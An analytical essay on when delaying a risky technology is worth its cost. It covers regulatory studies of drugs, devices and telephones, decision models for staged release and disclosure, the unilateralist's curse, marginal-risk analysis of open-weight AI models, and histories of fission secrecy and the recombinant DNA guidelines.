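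In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli object that a later paper by Carpenter and his colleagues also contains errors and omits confounding variables, other factors that could explain the link. For example, a drug with borderline trial results may keep reviewers busy until the deadline and also be more dangerous. Dangerous approvals would then cluster just before the deadline even if the deadline itself did no harm.

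### Medical devices

Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2016) found that the first high-risk medical device of each kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later ones. These figures imply that the pioneers waited about 28 months and the followers about 21. Carpenter's theory had predicted that the first drug for a disease would get through review faster than its followers, and earlier studies of drugs had found an advantage for early entrants. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports Stern's estimate that the delay costs a device company $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million needed to bring such a device to market.

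Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, so the longer review for the first product does not seem to come from new technology being harder to judge. The first applicant may instead be waiting while the regulator decides what evidence to ask for. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, Stern suggests that the regulator publish guidance sooner and communicate better. That would shorten the wait without lowering the standard of safety.

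Smaller companies are less likely to go first, so the delay may also keep some devices from being developed. A comparison of review times leaves out those devices, so it could understate the harm from delay. But it also doesn't show how many faults reviewers caught in the extra seven months.

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases where the FDA loosened its rules for some types of device but not others. The deregulated types then saw more and better new technologies than the comparison group, especially from small and inexperienced firms. The Cato Institute's summary of this work, also titled *Regulating the Innovators*, adds that deregulation can make products safer. FDA approval protects manufacturers from some lawsuits, so a company that loses this protection has more reason to be careful.

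The summary also says the same change could be worth up to $55 billion a year if the FDA extended it to 2,500 more types of device. This estimate is less reliable than the comparison behind it, because the FDA chose which types to deregulate and presumably began with those it considered safe, so the results may not carry over to the rest.

Lawsuits can hold back devices too, sometimes indirectly. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of a plastic made by DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients and Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, because the sales were tiny compared with the damages they might have to pay.

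Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after this happened. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others. Most of the firms that made the implants had not been in court themselves, but the claims that Vitek couldn't pay had moved up the supply chain and stopped other firms' products as well. The study measures patents rather than treatments, and it doesn't count patients who escaped injury because a bad implant never reached them.

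### Telephones

Voice messaging and mobile phones are useful cases because hardly anyone thought they were dangerous, so delaying them had almost no safety benefit. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated what American consumers lost because the industry's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), was slow to allow the two services. The commission and the courts spent years deciding whether local telephone companies could offer voice messaging. Cellular service did not start commercially until 1983, although engineers had worked it out well before. Hausman put the delays at up to about ten years.

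He estimated how demand for each service responded to its price, then calculated the price at which nobody would buy it. Before a service exists, consumers are in the same position as if it were on sale at that price, so they gain as much from its introduction as from a price cut from that level to the actual one. He estimated that by 1994 voice messaging was worth about $1.3 billion a year to consumers, and cellular service up to about $50 billion.

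Much of the $50 billion comes from the part of the demand curve near the price at which sales stop, where no one has sales data and the curve has to be extrapolated. Hausman's figures also describe the networks of the 1990s. A cellular service launched in 1973 would have had heavier phones, higher prices and far fewer people to call, and the early years of a delay cost less than the later ones. Even a fifth of his estimate would be a very large loss for a delay that protected almost nobody.

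### Sealed patents and buried projects

Governments sometimes delay a technology by keeping it secret. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret, mostly in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The office stopped examining their applications, and the applicants could not publish their inventions or apply for patents abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

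Gross (2019), in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, compared these inventions with similar ones that had stayed open. The orders kept the technology out of public view, but they also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it, which Gross traced through patent citations. The comparison is imperfect because officials picked inventions for their military value, and demand for some of those would have dropped in peacetime anyway. Citations also miss whatever the armed forces and their contractors built from the inventions in secret. Gross could not measure the security benefit of the orders, because nobody knows what Germany or Japan would have done with the applications.

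A company can also suppress a technology by buying it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for signs of the replacement effect among more than 16,000 drug projects. They compared projects whose buyer already had a drug that treated the same disease in the same way with projects whose buyer did not.

The overlapping projects were about 23% less likely to continue. The gap was widest when the buyer had few competitors and its own patent still had years to run, as one would expect if the buyer was protecting its profits. An estimated 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in the sample were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer aimed to end the project. These deals tended to fall just below the size at which companies must notify the competition authorities.

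A buyer may have an innocent reason to stop a project, such as knowing from its own drug that the approach is unlikely to work, but that would not explain why buyers whose patents had longer left to run stopped more often. It is harder to tell how much patients lost, because most drug projects fail in trials and no one knows which of the stopped ones would have succeeded.

### From invention to use

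Even after a product is approved and launched, people take time to start using it. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer technologies faster.

This average delay of 45 years is far longer than any in the studies of regulators, but harder to interpret. Comin and Hobijn usually couldn't observe when a country first used a technology, so they inferred the date from how its use grew later. Their average also combines delays from every possible cause. A country without railways in 1870 might have had a frightened ruler, no capital, a war or no coal. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much changing the rules could shorten the delay.

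Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will also spread slowly where mistakes are costly. One reason is safety. A hospital has to know how a tool behaves with its own patients, and a tool that did well in development may do badly with them. They cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital. The other reason is that organisations take time to adapt. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to rebuild them around many small motors instead of one central steam engine.

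Trying AI is also different from relying on it. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so little that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are now two years old and predate the wide use of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They also cover all kinds of work, including much where mistakes hardly matter.

The factory comparison may be misleading, however, because a factory owner had to buy motors and move walls, while an office can use AI on the computers it already has. An agent can follow the existing procedures and may write the software that connects it to the old records. AI companies can also use their models in their own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt them, so capabilities could keep rising quickly while the rest of the economy lags. This argument is persuasive for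 programming, where a test can reveal a mistake in seconds. It is weaker for medicine, where the harm from a bad decision may take years to appear, and for driverless cars, where a bad decision may kill someone.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about hospitals, slow adoption gives only limited protection against misuse, because a criminal who wants to break into a computer doesn't need a safety committee's approval or a reorganised workplace.

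### Why the cost of delay is easier to count

Most of these studies find that delay caused large losses, but this doesn't show that institutions should nearly always move faster, because the losses from delay are easier to measure than the disasters it prevents. Once a product goes on sale, economists can use its price and sales to estimate what people lost by not having it sooner, but they have no such data for a disaster that didn't happen.

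The problem is worst for rare disasters. Suppose a rule costs $400 million a year, close to Peltzman's estimate, and prevents a disaster that would otherwise have a 2% chance each year of doing $30 billion of damage. On average the rule prevents $600 million of damage a year, so it is worth having. Now suppose a researcher compares ten years under the rule with ten years in a similar country without it. The other country has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of avoiding the disaster for all ten years, in which case the researcher will find that the rule cost $4 billion and prevented nothing.

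In the remaining cases the researcher makes the opposite error, seeing a $30 billion disaster in ten years when the average is $6 billion, and so overrates the rule. Adding Vioxx to the user-fee calculation has a somewhat similar effect. The errors would cancel out if many countries ran the experiment, but there is only one FDA, and it has had only a few changes of this size.

The choice of what to study adds to the bias. Economists estimate the cost of delaying mobile phones because mobile phones succeeded. If a regulator stops a product that would have failed or hurt people, there is no later market to measure, and few people would think to study the decision.

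The statistical studies are still useful for countering officials' tendency to delay out of fear of blame. They are less useful for judging whether to delay a dangerous technology, unless someone also estimates the harm that delay avoids.

One way to do this without guessing the odds of a disaster is to calculate how likely it would have to be for the delay to be worth its cost. In the example above, $400 million divided by $30 billion is about 1.3% a year, or one disaster every 75 years. People can then debate whether a drug disaster of that size is more likely than that. For voice messaging, it is hard to think of any disaster to include in the calculation, so Hausman's conclusion still holds.

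## Decision models: when waiting is worth its cost

A break-even probability compares releasing a technology with never releasing it. Decision-makers can usually also wait, learn more and then decide. Economists call the benefit of keeping the decision open "option value". In an early analysis, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop land whose value in its natural state is still uncertain. Because preserved land can be developed later but development can't be undone, the prospect of learning more makes preservation worth more than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison suggests, even to a risk-neutral owner.

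According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, this extra value exists only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn something before taking it.

### A two-year example

Suppose a new technology gives its users benefits worth $10 million a year for two years, after which something better replaces it. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it is, it does $15 million of harm a year for ten years, or $150 million in total, because nobody can recall it. The developer can release it to everyone now, or first run a one-year trial with 5% of the users. The trial shows for certain whether the technology is dangerous, and the developer releases it in the second year only if it is safe.

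| | Release at once | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit in year one | 10 | 0.5 |
| Expected benefit in year two | 10 | 9 |
| Expected harm | −15 | −0.75 |
| Total | 5 | 8.75 |

Releasing at once passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since its net value of 5 is positive. But the trial is better because it gives up 10.5 in benefits to avoid 14.25 in expected harm.

Now suppose the developer can withdraw the product after a year, so that a dangerous version does only 15 of harm in total. Releasing at once is worth 20 if the product is safe and 10 − 15 = −5 if it isn't, which averages 17.5. The trial is worth 0.5 − 0.075 + 9 = 9.425. The product is as likely to be dangerous as before and does harm at the same rate, but releasing at once is now better than the trial because the developer can stop the harm. A full release that the developer can withdraw also tests whether the product is safe,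 and users get the whole benefit during the test.

The same calculation works for any probability of danger p. In the irreversible case, releasing at once has an expected value of 20 − 150p, and the trial has an expected value of 10.5 − 17.5p. The trial is better once p exceeds about 7%, although releasing at once still has a positive expected value up to about 13%. The trial is better than a permanent ban until p reaches 60%. If the developer can withdraw the product, releasing at once is better than the trial unless p is above two-thirds.

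Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that people use "option value" for two amounts. One is the value of learning to somebody who has already waited. In the example this is 9, because without the trial's result a release in the second year would have an expected value of −5 and the developer would do better to drop it. The other is the net gain from waiting, which is 8.75 − 5 = 3.75. A committee that gave the 9 as its reason for delay would leave out what is lost by waiting.

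The example leaves out discounting and rivals, and two of its other assumptions strongly affect the result. One is that the trial always detects the danger. If the trial detects only half of dangerous products, it is worth 1.75, which is less than releasing at once. It must detect about 73% of them to be as good as immediate release. Needing more time to test is therefore a good argument for delay only if the tests are good at detecting danger.

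The other assumption is that a trial with 5% of the users does 5% of the harm. This is reasonable for a drug with side effects, but not for an infectious organism or a file that people can copy, because one participant could start the whole disaster. The trial would then have an expected value of 0.5 − 15 + 9 = −5.5, which is worse than releasing at once or doing nothing. Such technologies need tests that keep them contained.

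### Adopting a technology step by step

A developer or regulator can also expand use gradually as evidence comes in. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous and, if it is, a 50% chance of causing a visible accident each year. The probability that it is dangerous falls to 5.3% after one year without an accident, 2.7% after two and 1.4% after three. Translators might gain 1 from using the technology and lose 5 if it turned out to be dangerous, so they should adopt it immediately, because the probability is already below their threshold of 20%. The operators of a power grid might gain 1 and lose 50, so they should wait until the probability is below 2%, which happens after three years without an accident.

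In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, where society learns about the risk of misuse over time. They find that adoption should be slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, they find that a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because the improvement also raises the amount a disaster could destroy, while a short wait gives up only the early, smaller gains. In the model, firms that don't pay for all the damage adopt too quickly, and a single rule for every sector helps but generally can't fix this.

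Whether these results apply to a real technology depends on where the evidence comes from. Laboratory research can continue during a delay, but some faults appear only in use. If a fault affects one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people has less than a 10% chance of showing it at least once, while a release to 200,000 has an 86% chance. A regulator who keeps use very low may therefore learn almost nothing by waiting. This is a reason to go faster if the harm is reversible. If the harm is irreversible, waiting only postpones the release unless it produces evidence in some other way.

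The regulator also has to rely on what developers report. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) addresses the problem that those who know most about a new technology often disagree with the regulator about how far to develop it, so they have little reason to reveal what they believe. It looks for the rule that does best in the worst case, without assuming anything about how the developer learns. One fairly simple answer is a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation. This resembles a "regulatory sandbox", in which a firm may test a product on a limited scale under supervision.

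### How long to keep a software flaw secret

In the examples so far, waiting helps the decision-maker learn, but it can also give somebody else time to prepare. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor that makes it before telling the public, so that the vendor can write a patch to fix the flaw. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) ask how long the vendor should have before the flaw is made public. They assume that this deadline affects how quickly the vendor works, so a planner can't treat the repair time as fixed.

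Suppose the flaw costs users an average of $10,000 a week while it is secret, because some criminals find it on their own, and $100,000 a week once it is public. A patch that takes T weeks costs the vendor $1,000,000 ÷ T, because working faster requires more engineers. The vendor also has to compensate users for a quarter of their losses. If the flaw stays secret until the patch is ready, the vendor minimizes its own costs by taking 20 weeks, and the combined cost to vendor and users is $250,000. Taking 10 weeks would minimize the combined cost, at $200,000.

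A planner can get this result by announcing that the flaw will become public after 10 weeks. Each week past that deadline would cost the vendor $25,000 in compensation and save it less than $10,000 in engineering, so the vendor finishes on time. A five-week deadline is too short, because the vendor hurries but still takes a little over six weeks, and the week of public exposure helps raise the total cost to about $340,000.

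Arora and his colleagues find more generally that vendors tend to patch later than is best for society, and that a planner should shorten the protected period to hurry them. An open-ended delay "until the defences are ready" therefore removes the pressure on those who are supposed to be preparing them.

### When several people can release the same thing

A planner can set a deadline only if nobody else is able to publish first. If several people hold a dangerous technology, the least cautious of them decides whether it is released. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many releases even if everyone cares only about the common good.

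Let V be the true value of releasing, and suppose that each of N holders estimates it with an independent random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that at least one of them wrongly thinks a harmful release would be good is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single holder makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one holder does is about 50% with four holders and 82% with ten. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose estimate is far too high, even if each member's judgment is just as good. Thomas Austin may have been such a person. He brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm, though many people could have released rabbits there before him.

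A holder can correct for this without talking to the others. If she is about to release something and suspects that all the others have decided against it, their restraint is evidence that she has overestimated the value of releasing it. In a version of the model where the true values are centred on zero, each holder should release only if her estimate is above 0.54 when there are two holders, or above 1 when there are four. Holders who can communicate can pool their data or take a majority vote. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest holder decide, would remove the bias, though it wouldn't correct that holder's own mistakes.

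The bias reverses, toward too few releases, if any one person can block a release. If releasing would be worth +1 and each of five people has a veto, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. A company that requires five departments to approve a product has this problem. It resembles the problem of the many patent owners, except that nobody here is acting selfishly.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should conform more to the group than their own judgment suggests, but they concede that much progress came from people who ignored their peers. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, when most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites this concession as a reason to reject the principle.

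The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may be more likely to remember the mavericks who were right than those who were wrong. Like the ten-year comparison of drug rules, it would also probably miss a rare disaster. But the numbers above probably overstate the bias, since they are based on the assumption that the holders make independent errors. Four AI companies whose staff read the same papers and run the same tests may make the same mistake, in which case they are closer to one holder than to four, and a vote among them wouldn't help much.

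### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

The curse explains why a harmful release is likely, but decision-makers still have to estimate V. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) analyzes one part of V for AI research, whether publishing would help people misuse a technology more than it would help others stop them. The paper leaves out economic and scientific benefits, so a publication that fails this test could still be worthwhile.

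Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether they could use it. Their term "Goldilocks zone" describes the attackers for whom publication makes the most difference, those skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight helps experts who had nearly worked it out. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could write their own from the paper. Trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

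Defenders must be able to get and use the knowledge too, and somebody must then find a remedy and get it to everyone who needs it. This is easy with software, because a patch often takes only weeks to write and can spread through automatic updates. It is much harder with locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publication hardly helps defenders against nuclear weapons, because knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

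Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse would be more like the locks. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Tools that detect AI output may not solve the problem, because attackers can use them to filter out the output that would be caught. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that the articles left after such filtering were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

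They were writing in 2020, when people worried mostly about fake text and voices. Engineers can repair the software flaws that a model such as Claude Mythos Preview finds, so releasing it should help defenders more than releasing a voice imitator would. But releasing such a model is still not much like disclosing a single flaw, which leads to one patch. The model also lets attackers look for more flaws, and it may find them faster than volunteers can fix them.

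### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that analysts should judge an open-weight model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what attackers could do without it. Under their method, an analyst first specifies a threat, such as email fraud, and estimates how much of it exists without the model and how well current defences work. She then looks for evidence of what the model adds, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states her assumptions.

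Suppose 1,000 amateurs attempt a certain fraud each year, and 20 succeed using a search engine and free software. If 30 would succeed with the new model, releasing it would add ten frauds a year, or fewer if the banks have a cheap response. A test that counted only the successes with the model would exaggerate the added risk threefold. A test that compared the model's users with people who had no computer would probably exaggerate it too.

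Judging each release only by the risk it adds can understate the total increase, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time and every new model multiplies that rate by 1.2, no single release looks important, but after ten the rate is above 6%. The same reasoning can justify a release before any equivalent model is available. Each of five developers could argue that its release adds no risk because one of the other four will publish an equivalent model anyway, and all five could publish.

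Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude that argument from the decision. They would let a researcher consider whether attackers might discover something independently, but not justify publishing on the grounds that other researchers soon will. In their view, she should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. This rule goes too far if another version is already public, since withholding a second copy then achieves very little. It is persuasive when the other releases haven't happened yet, because they depend partly on developers making the same excuse. A committee could calculate both the harm its own release would add today and the harm if every developer in its position released too. The choice of baseline matters in practice because some AI companies now use marginal risk in their rules.

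### Whom withholding delays

A single figure for marginal risk hides differences between groups. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calculates the risk separately for each group and accounts for time. An organised criminal group that can't get a model from its developer may steal it, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a rival developer's version. Each route has its own yearly rate of success, and the group's combined rate is the sum of these. At a combined rate of 0.95 a year, a group that still has no substitute has about a 0.26% chance (0.95 ÷ 365) of getting one on any given day.

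If substitutes arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance that a group still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model gives everyone access immediately, so it raises the group's expected capability at year t by q × e^(−λt), where q is the capability's value to the group. Setting q to 1 gives these results after one year:

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait for a substitute | What release adds after one year |
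|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders without early access | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other route | about 0 | very long | nearly 1 |

Release therefore adds more capability to defenders than to skilled adversaries, because withholding would have held the defenders back for longer, but it adds the most to opportunists. If a unit of capability prevents as much harm in a defender's hands as it causes in a skilled adversary's, the net benefit from those two groups is only 0.11. The harm from opportunists outweighs that benefit if they do more than about a ninth as much harm per unit as skilled adversaries. Being unable to recall the model is a further disadvantage of release.

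The order of the first two rows can also change. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders. Adversaries can also gain more than defenders despite finding substitutes faster, if the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence. If adversaries already have an equivalent model, withholding is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm by others to outweigh what defenders and ordinary users lose.

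The paper also compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. Skilled users can remove the safeguards, but they may still deter casual users. At the paper's starting values, the defender-first window does best, slightly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, open weights with safeguards does best in 43.6% of cases, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 6.8%.

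These percentages do not show how often each policy would be right in reality. The paper calls its values "illustrative assumptions", and nobody has measured the rates of 0.95 and 0.70. Controlled access wins 7.7% of the time with a narrower range of values and 32.3% with a wider one. Replacing these assumptions with real data is hard. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, but a gap between release dates doesn't measure how long a particular gang or hospital needs to get a model working. The exponential formula also rules out common shocks, such as one leak that supplies everyone on the same day.

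### The chance that a defender-first window works

In a defender-first window, chosen organisations get the model immediately and everyone else gets it after a delay τ. The window gives them a real head start only if they finish installing their protections before it closes and before skilled adversaries obtain a substitute for the model.

Suppose defenders finish at a rate μ and adversaries find a substitute at a rate λ. The chance that the defenders are still working at time t is e^(−μt), and the chance that the adversaries still have nothing is e^(−λt). For the defenders to win in the next short interval dt, both must be true and the defenders must then finish, which has a probability of μ × e^(−μt) × e^(−λt) × dt. Adding up these intervals from 0 to τ gives

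P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

This formula is Proposition 5 in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. The fraction at the front is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the bracket is the chance that someone finishes before the window closes. The paper assumes a μ of 2.50, so defenders take about five months on average. With its λ of 0.95, defenders finish first within a one-year window about 70% of the time.

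| Defenders' rate μ | Adversaries' rate λ | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 0.95 | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 2.50 | 2.85 | 34% | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| 0.50 | 4.00 | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

In the top row, extending the window from three months to six helps a good deal, but extending it beyond a year adds almost nothing. In the bottom row, which uses one of the paper's warning cases, a window of any length is nearly useless. Speeding up the defenders would help more than giving them more time. If μ rose from 0.50 to 2.50 in that case, the chance of success in a year would be about 38%. Funding engineers to test and install patches may therefore be more useful than another six months of secrecy.

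Like the substitution rates, μ is an assumption. The formula also describes one typical defender and leaves out patches that don't work and chosen organisations that leak the model. A 70% chance for those inside the window does nothing for a hospital outside it, unless the protections also reach the hospital through an update to software it already uses. The paper therefore recommends ending the window when certain results are achieved, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of on a set date. Arora's vendor is a reason to keep a final deadline as well, since defenders have less reason to hurry if being late extends the window.

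### The quantities a decision needs

To use these models, a release committee would have to estimate the following quantities. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists the last six as unmeasured.

- The benefit that users lose in each month of delay, and which users lose it.
- The probability and size of the harm that release would add to what people can already do.
- The share of that harm that the developer could still stop after release.
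- The chance that a trial or delay of a given length would reveal the danger, and the harm that the trial itself could do.
- The number of others who could release the same thing, and how far their judgments rest on the same evidence.
- The time that skilled adversaries need to get an adequate substitute by any route.
- The time and money that different kinds of defenders need to get one legally.
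- The time between a defender's first access and a working, installed protection.
- The number of attackers who could act only after an easy public release, and the harm they would do.
- The extra protection that comes from wider participation, and the cost of turning the capability into an attack compared with the cost of turning it into a defence.
- The chance that a developer's controls block legitimate defensive work, the time it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

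## Case histories: fission, recombinant DNA, bird flu, software flaws and driverless cars

People deciding whether to release a dangerous technology have rarely known any of these quantities. In the spring of 1939, physicists had a few weeks to decide whether to publish measurements that might lead to an atomic bomb, and most doubted that anyone could build one. Biologists, software companies and car regulators have since faced similar decisions, usually with more time and other ways to enforce a delay.

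### Fission, 1939–40

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, realised that if a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the energy released would grow explosively. Two years later he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that the leading British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he was then considering.

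In January 1939 Szilard learned that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. Whether fission could sustain a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each split released. Only two groups were doing the experiment to find out. One, at Columbia University in New York, included Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi. Frédéric Joliot led the other in Paris. Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be cautious but disagreed about what that meant. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he thought they should assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions, while Fermi thought they should play down the possibility.

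Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would cable if they agreed to do so. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American journal. Szilard then pressed his colleagues to have the journal hold the papers back. Fermi thought this was wrong but accepted the majority's view.

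At the end of March, Szilard's circle sent a detailed plan to Paris. Authors would submit papers as usual so that journals could certify who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print the papers until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results in manuscript. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington group working on uranium promised their support. Niels Bohr, the most eminent physicist involved, went along although he doubted it would work. The main thing still missing was Joliot's agreement.

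Joliot refused, partly because he believed in open science, but he also had practical reasons. He doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which he expected long before any bomb. Copies of papers passing between four countries would probably reach Germany anyway. A news release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced his result, so the secret seemed to be out. Smyth's official American history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, gives a different reason, that a letter had appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. In both versions, Joliot thought that others were already publishing.

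The Columbia group gave up and told the journal to print its papers. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries then started official research programmes. A single refusal had ended the arrangement, as the unilateralist's curse would predict, though Joliot may have been right that the research would have leaked anyway.

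Physicists in the United States began to restrict publication on fission in 1940, a year after an earlier attempt had failed. When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States continued. Leo Szilard asked a new government committee to impose secrecy, but in April 1940 an admiral suggested only that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors, and that spring he persuaded other physicists to withhold theirs. He also proposed paying young physicists who gave up a publication, since they had not yet established their reputations.

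In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, who hadn't seen the connection between their work and bombs, published a result that pointed towards plutonium. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist on a committee of the National Research Council, was by then asking journal editors to send him any paper they had doubts about. (Weart dates his proposal to about June, Smyth to April.) He would circulate the paper by post to a few physicists, who would advise whether to print it. Physicists whose papers were withheld could expect to publish them later, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

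The arrangement was voluntary, and the editors took part. Smyth calls it very successful and says it was still nominally in effect in June 1945, although by then most physicists were doing war work and the committee had almost nothing left to read. It worked partly because France was falling to the German army and few people still needed persuading. It also needed far fewer people to agree than Szilard's 1939 plan, which depended on every laboratory. Breit's plan depended on the editors of a few journals, so an American physicist who disagreed with it had nowhere prominent to publish.

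One of the withheld results may have mattered a great deal. Fermi and a student had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but a senior colleague at Columbia eventually persuaded him. German scientists measured the same quantity later in 1940, got it wrong, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is speculative, since the secrecy was so valuable only because the Germans made a mistake that nobody could have counted on. The secrecy also kept the measurement from allied researchers in Britain and France, who dismissed carbon too.

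### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. A bacterium that carries it can copy the added genes and may produce the proteins they code for, such as human insulin. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the worry about it to a summer class in 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, told the class that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and contacted Berg to insist that the experiment stop, and Mertz abandoned it.

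Two years later another of Berg's students, working with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, successfully put animal DNA into bacteria. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments. The committee could not enforce the pause, which was supposed to last until an international meeting could decide what to do. That meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

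The participants had almost no data on the danger. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, admitted that their estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The participants decided that most of the work should go ahead under containment that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The four levels of containment ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks, showering on the way out and sterilising the waste. The riskier experiments also required host bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, which the participants expected to improve safety by many orders of magnitude. They deferred a few kinds of experiment altogether, including work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

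Berg and colleagues wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as evidence came in. They called their risk ratings interim, to be raised or lowered with experience, and asked for research on whether laboratory bacteria survive in the wild. This approach makes Asilomar one of the clearest early examples of staging. The experiments that people feared were also the ones that could show whether the fear was justified, and containment let scientists do many of them without first assuming they were safe.

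The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). From then on, an advisory committee discussed each proposal in public before the NIH director made a decision on it. The guidelines applied to work that NIH funded, and other federal agencies adopted them. Private companies could choose whether to comply.

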